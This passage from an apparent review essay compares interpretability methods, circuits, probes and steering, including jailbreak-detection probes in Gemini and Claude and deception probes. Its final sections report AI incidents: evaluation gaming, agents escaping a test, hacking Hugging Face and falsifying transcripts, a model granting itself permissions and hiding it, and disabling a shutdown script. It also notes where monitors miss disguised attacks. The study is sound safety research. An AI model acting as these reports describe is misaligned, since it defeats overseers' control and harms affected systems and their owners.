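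Korznikov and colleagues had randomised parts of the SAE and kept the language model intact. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. They scored readability much as Korznikov and colleagues did, except that the language model doing the scoring had to judge whether the tokens marked in new texts were the right ones.

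In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, although random networks did relatively worse in small models. In a further control, each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The test can therefore detect a complete lack of structure.

Random networks can have readable features because text is already structured. Most of these features responded to a single token or a few tokens, which requires no learned computation. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, as expected if those layers respond to more abstract things, but not in random networks. They conclude that average readability scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found learned features. They do not conclude that SAEs fail to find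 them, and they cite earlier work on chess-playing transformers where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

### Circuits that change with the data

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much circuits change when researchers repeat the search for them. The study used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, making verbs agree with their subjects, and completing a date range with a later year. It varied the prompts, the strength of the corruption, the gradient approximation, and the method of combining scores across prompts.

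They compared circuits by their *Jaccard index*, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 72, their index is 72/128, or 0.56.

| What the researchers changed | Average Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| Used new datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
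| Reworded the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new prompts did. The rows are not strictly comparable, since the researchers did not reword the agreement prompts. Many of the circuits were also poor, and there is little reason to expect poor circuits to resemble each other. In the instruction-tuned Llama, every circuit for indirect objects disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also reports poor circuits. Of the 59 circuits found by plain EAP, 17 had a faithfulness below 0.3 on the task variant used to find them, where 1 matches the full model and 0 the fully ablated one.

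Circuits that work about equally well can still differ, which is more worrying. On the date task, EAP-ig found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in the same Llama model under two different settings. Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about a fifth of prompts, but the two circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086).

Faster approximations cause only part of the instability. In GPT-2 Small, Méloux and colleagues also measured the effect of each connection exactly, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP, a faster approximation, it often exceeded the mean. The average can still be precise when prompts vary this much. With 1,000 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of only 1.6% of the mean. But when researchers turn the scores into a circuit, a tiny change in a score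 can push a connection above or below the cutoff.

Better scores help with this. EAP-ig gives equal weight to the gradient at each point on the path from the corrupted input to the clean one. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises to 1, while the gradient is 4 in the first half and 2 in the second. EAP-ig gives a score of 3, although the activation moved only while the gradient was 2. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that point, which gives the correct score of 2. When Wu, Tonin and Cevher resampled the prompts, their circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-ig's did, and often more.

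They also found a circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts written from several templates. The circuits formed two groups, depending on the template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in countless ways.

But circuits with different connections can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for copying a sequence of tokens, using groups of tokens that ranged from common to rare. The connections differed between groups, and even between repeated runs on the same group. Yet connections found with one group also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the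 circuits' performance.

Their tests could also detect a real difference. When they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, the two circuits differed in function as well as structure. Low overlap between circuits, such as that between the two groups in GPT-2 Small, therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has two mechanisms.

### Ablations that miss and patches that mislead

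Ablation can miss a component that matters if other components take over its role, as backup heads did for the name movers in GPT-2 Small. McGrath and colleagues (2023) named such self-repair the hydra effect. In the example with A and B, a recording reveals both units because both carry the signal in every run, but it can miss a backup component, which may do nothing until another component is ablated. Researchers can look for backups by ablating components together, but GPT-2 Small's 144 heads already make 10,296 pairs.

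Patching can produce the opposite error, where an intervention works for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network of three units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always 0 in normal use, so h₃ determines the output. When x = 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Replacing h₃ with its value from a run with x = 5 changes the output to 5, as it should.

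Now suppose researchers swap along the direction that points equally towards h₁ and h₂. The runs differ by 4 in h₁ and not at all in h₂, so the swap adds 2 to each. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has the predicted effect because it turns the difference in h₁ into a change in the dormant h₂, even though neither unit affects the output in normal use.

DAS can find such directions because it searches for swaps with the predicted effect. Makelov and colleagues used it to look for a direction encoding the position of the names in GPT-2 Small's indirect-object task. Patching along one direction in the layer 8 MLP reduced the logit difference by 47%, but patching the whole MLP did not reduce it. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 14%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect,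 reducing the logit difference by 141% before the same check and 128% after it. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check can reject a correct direction. In the three-unit network, they removed the ignored part of the h₃ direction, and the patched output was 1.8 when it should have been 5. They got 1.8 because they did not rescale the rest of the direction to length one, as the patching formula requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 for both the h₃ direction and the misleading one. Either way, the check does not single out the misleading direction in this network.

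They also note that patching along the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components share the signal, so a single one can matter without changing the answer. Both groups expect such directions to be common and disagree mainly about whether to call them illusions. Someone who wants to know how a model normally works should still be wary of a direction that has an effect when patched if patching the whole layer has none.

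False matches are easier to find when researchers have more freedom in how they map activations to an algorithm's variables. DAS allows only rotations, but Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that flexible nonlinear maps can match almost any algorithm to any network, including a random one. Roughly speaking, if each input produces a different activation, the map can work as a lookup table that sends each swap to an activation that produces the desired output. The map then does the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

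### How to test a finding

Researchers need ordinary statistics to tell whether an intervention's effect is larger than chance would produce and whether it would hold on a new set of prompts. This is true even when no regression on recorded activations could have answered the causal question.

To compare a finding with random networks, researchers choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness. They run the same analysis on the trained network and on B random ones, and calculate

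p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none does, p is about 0.01, the lowest value that 100 random networks can give.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three kinds of probe. For sentiment in BERT, every trained layer clearly beat random guessing, but none was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. The third probe predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M, and the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained token vectors. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.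 The test measures whether training made information easier to read, so a layer that fails it may still contain the information.

Researchers can measure instability with the *bootstrap*. They draw prompts from their dataset at random, allowing repeats, until they have a new dataset of the same size, then rerun the entire search on it. They repeat both steps many times. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Prompts from the same template are not independent, so resampling whole templates would be safer.

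The choice of score matters too, because average faithfulness can hide errors on individual prompts. Suppose a model's logit differences on two prompts are 2 and 6, and a circuit gives 6 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit looks 100% faithful. Researchers could instead calculate explained variance, as they would for a regression:

1 − ((2 − 6)² + (6 − 2)²) / ((2 − 4)² + (6 − 4)²) = −3.

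A negative value means that the circuit predicts the model's behaviour worse than simply using the average of 4 every time.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed formal tests for a circuit that researchers have already found. One test asks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a given size. The researchers proceed as follows:

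1. They build 100 random circuits by adding random paths from the input to the output until each has enough connections.
2. They replace the activations outside each circuit with those from an altered prompt, and measure how closely the circuit's output matches the full model's.
3. They count how many random circuits the candidate beats.

If the true rate were exactly 90%, the candidate would beat 96 or more of the 100 about 2.4% of the time, and 95 or more about 5.8% of the time. It must therefore beat at least 96 to pass at a 5% threshold.

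The indirect-object circuit passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections, so its faithfulness was not due to luck or size. But removing about 20% of its connections had little effect. The researchers tested whether removing each connection mattered more than removing a randomly added one, using a Bonferroni correction to account for the number of tests.

They also tested whether each circuit and the full model outperformed each other equally often, and whether the model's performance without the circuit was unrelated to its normal performance. Two circuits that other researchers had built into networks passed all three stricter tests. None of the four circuits discovered in trained transformers passed all three, although the induction circuit passed two.

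Passing the last two tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes whenever the data don't show a problem. A flawed circuit is more likely to pass when the sample is small, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

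## Detecting and steering behaviour: which methods do better in practice

An engineer can judge a detector for dangerous requests by how many it catches, how often it raises false alarms and how much it costs to run. None of these measures requires finding the right circuit, so ordinary statistics should do best at detection. Since 2025, several groups have tested this, including two companies that have built probes into the safeguards for their own models.

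### Harmful requests in disguise

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They expected a probe built on a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, because using so few features would make it less likely to pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples.

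The probes' training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful requests had jailbreaks added. Some innocent requests contained harmful text, for example asking how many words were in it, so that a probe could not succeed by spotting alarming words. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and used new jailbreaks and new innocent requests, such as asking for synonyms of the key words.

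The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 SAE features fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

One reason is that SAEs lose information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, it scored about 0.001 lower than the ordinary probe on the training data but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAE may represent accidental patterns just as well as the relevant ones. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

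Before the comparison began, the SAE had already helped reveal a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two datasets responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences, which also helped the linear probe. They acknowledge that this biases the comparison against SAEs, since a linear probe trained on the original data would presumably have relied on question marks.

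### A hundred and thirteen classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. They asked whether SAE probes would help a researcher who already had five ordinary methods: logistic regression, PCA followed by regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and then recorded its score on separate test data.

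The separate test data matter because there are many SAEs to choose from. Suppose ten equally good probes each have a true AUROC of 0.90, and chance moves each measured score by about 0.01. The highest measured score will average about 0.915. Reporting that score would make SAEs look better than they are.

When data were plentiful and balanced, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them among the candidate methods slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues then cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as text in another language, they often did worse than logistic regression.

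The readable descriptions of SAE features helped explain some failures. In one task, the probe had to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". One of the eight features it used responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to objects and materials in scientific experiments. When the researchers kept only the most relevant feature, the AUROC on altered text rose by 0.024. However, they could find many of the same dataset problems with simpler methods, such as looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe.

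These results compare two ordinary classifiers, one fitted to activations and the other to SAE features, though they are sometimes taken as a failure of mechanistic interpretability in general. The comparisons left out activation patching and circuit tracing, and it is hard to see how they could have included them, since those methods don't label prompts. A probe that detects harmful intent better than an SAE still doesn't show how the model gets from a harmful request to a refusal.

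### Steering

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested both detection and steering in Gemma 2 models. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models better than any method that changed their internals. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

Later in 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. They argued that features that respond to a concept in the input often don't produce it in the output. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, SAE steering improved two- or threefold and became competitive with methods trained on labelled data. The two green features that Goel and colleagues studied are a small example of the same problem.

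Steering has also been useful where prompting would be awkward. Neel Nanda and his co-authors describe an example from Anthropic in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay on the approach of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

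The 8% figure is hard to interpret because steering might cause misbehaviour as a side effect. The researchers also found several directions that stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. A model that stops mentioning a test may still be aware of it, so the lack of such remarks doesn't show that the steering worked.

### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to detect than harmful intent, partly because researchers have few natural examples for training probes. They usually tell a model to lie, so a probe may learn to recognise the instruction rather than the lie.

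*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five probes on pairs of identical answers, one of which was deceptive only because of its system prompt. Three of the probes had a perfect AUROC on new examples of the same kind, but the best probe scored only 0.722 on two unfamiliar datasets combined. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on the dataset in which context again determined which answers were deceptive. In the other dataset, Roleplaying, the deception was in the answer itself, and the best score was 0.706. An earlier probe by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, so deception may be easier to detect in larger models.

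A probe can also pass a seemingly demanding test for a trivial reason. *Rift* (2026) collected true and false answers about geography, science and history from a small Qwen model. A probe trained only on history scored perfectly on the other two subjects. But every request for a lie began with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short direct question. As the paper acknowledges, the probe may have learned to recognise the invitation. The invitation was the same for all three subjects, so testing the probe on new subjects could not rule this out.

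More varied training data can improve probes a lot. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. After ordinary training, the probes were fragile and seemed to do worse in larger models. After training on several styles of text, they averaged an AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on unseen styles in both the 4-billion and the 27-billion-parameter models. The signal was already in the models, but the original training data were too narrow for the probes to detect it.

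A probe that works on a new style of text may still fail on a new kind of deception, which is a larger change. To catch a model that lies on its own initiative, a probe must work when no one has told the model to lie. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

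Better examples are available for some kinds of misbehaviour, such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and describes probes built to detect it in real time.

### Probes in Gemini and Claude

The most convincing evidence that regression is useful comes from companies that run probes on their own models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to identify because legitimate security work involves very similar requests.

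The standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, which fails on long prompts. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 10, and it is hidden in a prompt whose other 899,900 tokens each score −1. The average is

(100 × 10 − 899,900) / 900,000 ≈ −0.999,

almost the same as if the request were not there. If the probe uses its highest score instead, it will find the request, but a single misleading token among hundreds of thousands can then set off a false alarm. One probe of this type caught every long attack and also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

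| Classifier | Ordinary short requests flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Newly disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging linear probe | 1.1% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.2% |

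The weighted error also covers some other tests, and it counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By this measure, the selected probe did nearly as well as a full language model asked to judge each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It missed far more of the newly disguised attacks than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, so it is weakest against someone actively trying to evade detection.

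False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. In a million short requests, the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Only about one flagged request in 78 would be a real attack, so blocking every flagged request would annoy many legitimate users.

A *cascade* deals with this by using the probe to decide which prompts need a closer look. Kramár and colleagues trusted the probe when its score was very high or very low and sent the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending it 8% of the prompts gave a lower error than using either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since used their findings to put probes into public versions of Gemini.

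Anthropic uses a similar design. Its earlier system, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), screened conversations with separate language models, which added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) screens them first with a linear probe, which reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model generates text. A separate language model then examines only the conversations the probe flags. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the second model at 45%.

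The probe takes little extra compute because Claude has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. A probe on all 46 layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Over a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of conversations, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The full system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to examine every conversation with a language model. People paid to attack it spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability, but none found a jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions.

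The new system's refusal rate is much lower than the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, but the probe probably isn't the reason. A version that examined every conversation without a probe had a slightly lower rate still, 0.038%. The probe clearly made the system much cheaper to run. It also made different mistakes from the language models, so combining the two caught more attacks than either did alone.

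### The case for starting simple

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses results like these to argue that researchers should choose a task with a measurable result and try the easiest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering. They should turn to more complicated methods only when these fail. The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but the essay says they learned far more about whether SAEs were useful by testing them on tasks.

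According to the essay, SAEs can still be useful when researchers don't know what to look for. For example, two researchers studying hallucinations came across SAE features that seemed to show whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer when it should have admitted ignorance, or claim ignorance when it knew the answer.

The team is also pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering a large model. SAEs leave errors that show no sign of going away, self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret, and modern AI agents spread their work over many steps and tools. The team does not rule out success, but wants ambitious projects to be judged by the same practical tests as other work.

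Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable has since made some people more hopeful. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes two OpenAI employees who call it possibly a major moment in scientific history, and another commentator who notes that interpretability researchers were much less excited. Mowshowitz considers it an important update but doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon. He also warns that Cammarata's older and newer percentages are not directly comparable.

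Some critics of the emphasis on measurable tasks argue that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be used. Defenders answer that most progress comes from small improvements. The essay's own leading example gives the critics some support, because the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when Anthropic's researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, who leads that group, finds measurable tasks helpful mainly as a final check.

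A second objection is that a method can score better without helping anyone understand the model, so a team that skips the mechanism has to do more validation. If nobody knows what a probe responds to, the team can only find out whether it works on long prompts, other languages or new jailbreaks by testing it on each. Kramár and colleagues needed nine sets of test data, and their averaging probe would have looked fine if they had tested it only on short requests. But researchers who know a circuit would still have to test it on new data, because the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found also changed with the prompts.

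### Finding out why

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards practical work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a shift away from the team's long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms. The team now concentrates on monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, along with some basic science.

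Lindsey gives two main reasons for the urgency. First, newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and people want to know why.

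A probe may be enough for monitoring, which is a prediction task, but explaining an incident is a different task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says that a monitor reading the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier. The warning would have been very useful, but it would not have explained the agents' behaviour.

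The outside investigators had to rely mostly on what the agents had written. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts and a message board. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and the investigators found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and their report never mentions activations.

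Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes incidents involving early versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the model altered a file to give itself a permission it lacked, then removed the evidence and described this as tidying up. Internal representations of concealment were active at the time. In another, a user asked for changes that required deleting files but forgot to provide a tool for deleting them. The model emptied the files instead, while a representation of guilt and shame was active. Reading the activations might have helped detect this behaviour, but it would not have been conclusive.

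These readings are good evidence that the model represented its actions as wrong, which did not appear in its written output. They are weaker evidence about why it acted. To test whether the representation of concealment caused the cover-up, researchers would have to suppress that representation and see whether the model still hid what it had done.

Anthropic also used a tool that puts activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a tool works. One language model describes an activation in text, a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. This training does not directly reward true explanations, so the researchers checked important findings by other means, such as varying the prompt. During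 an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

Researchers can sometimes test what causes a behaviour by changing the prompt instead of the model's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. This could have been a sign of self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

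That was a causal experiment, although it needed no patching or circuit. It also identified a clearer instruction as a repair, which would be sensible only if the cause was confusion. A probe trained to detect resistance to shutdown might have worked equally well whether the cause was confusion or self-preservation.
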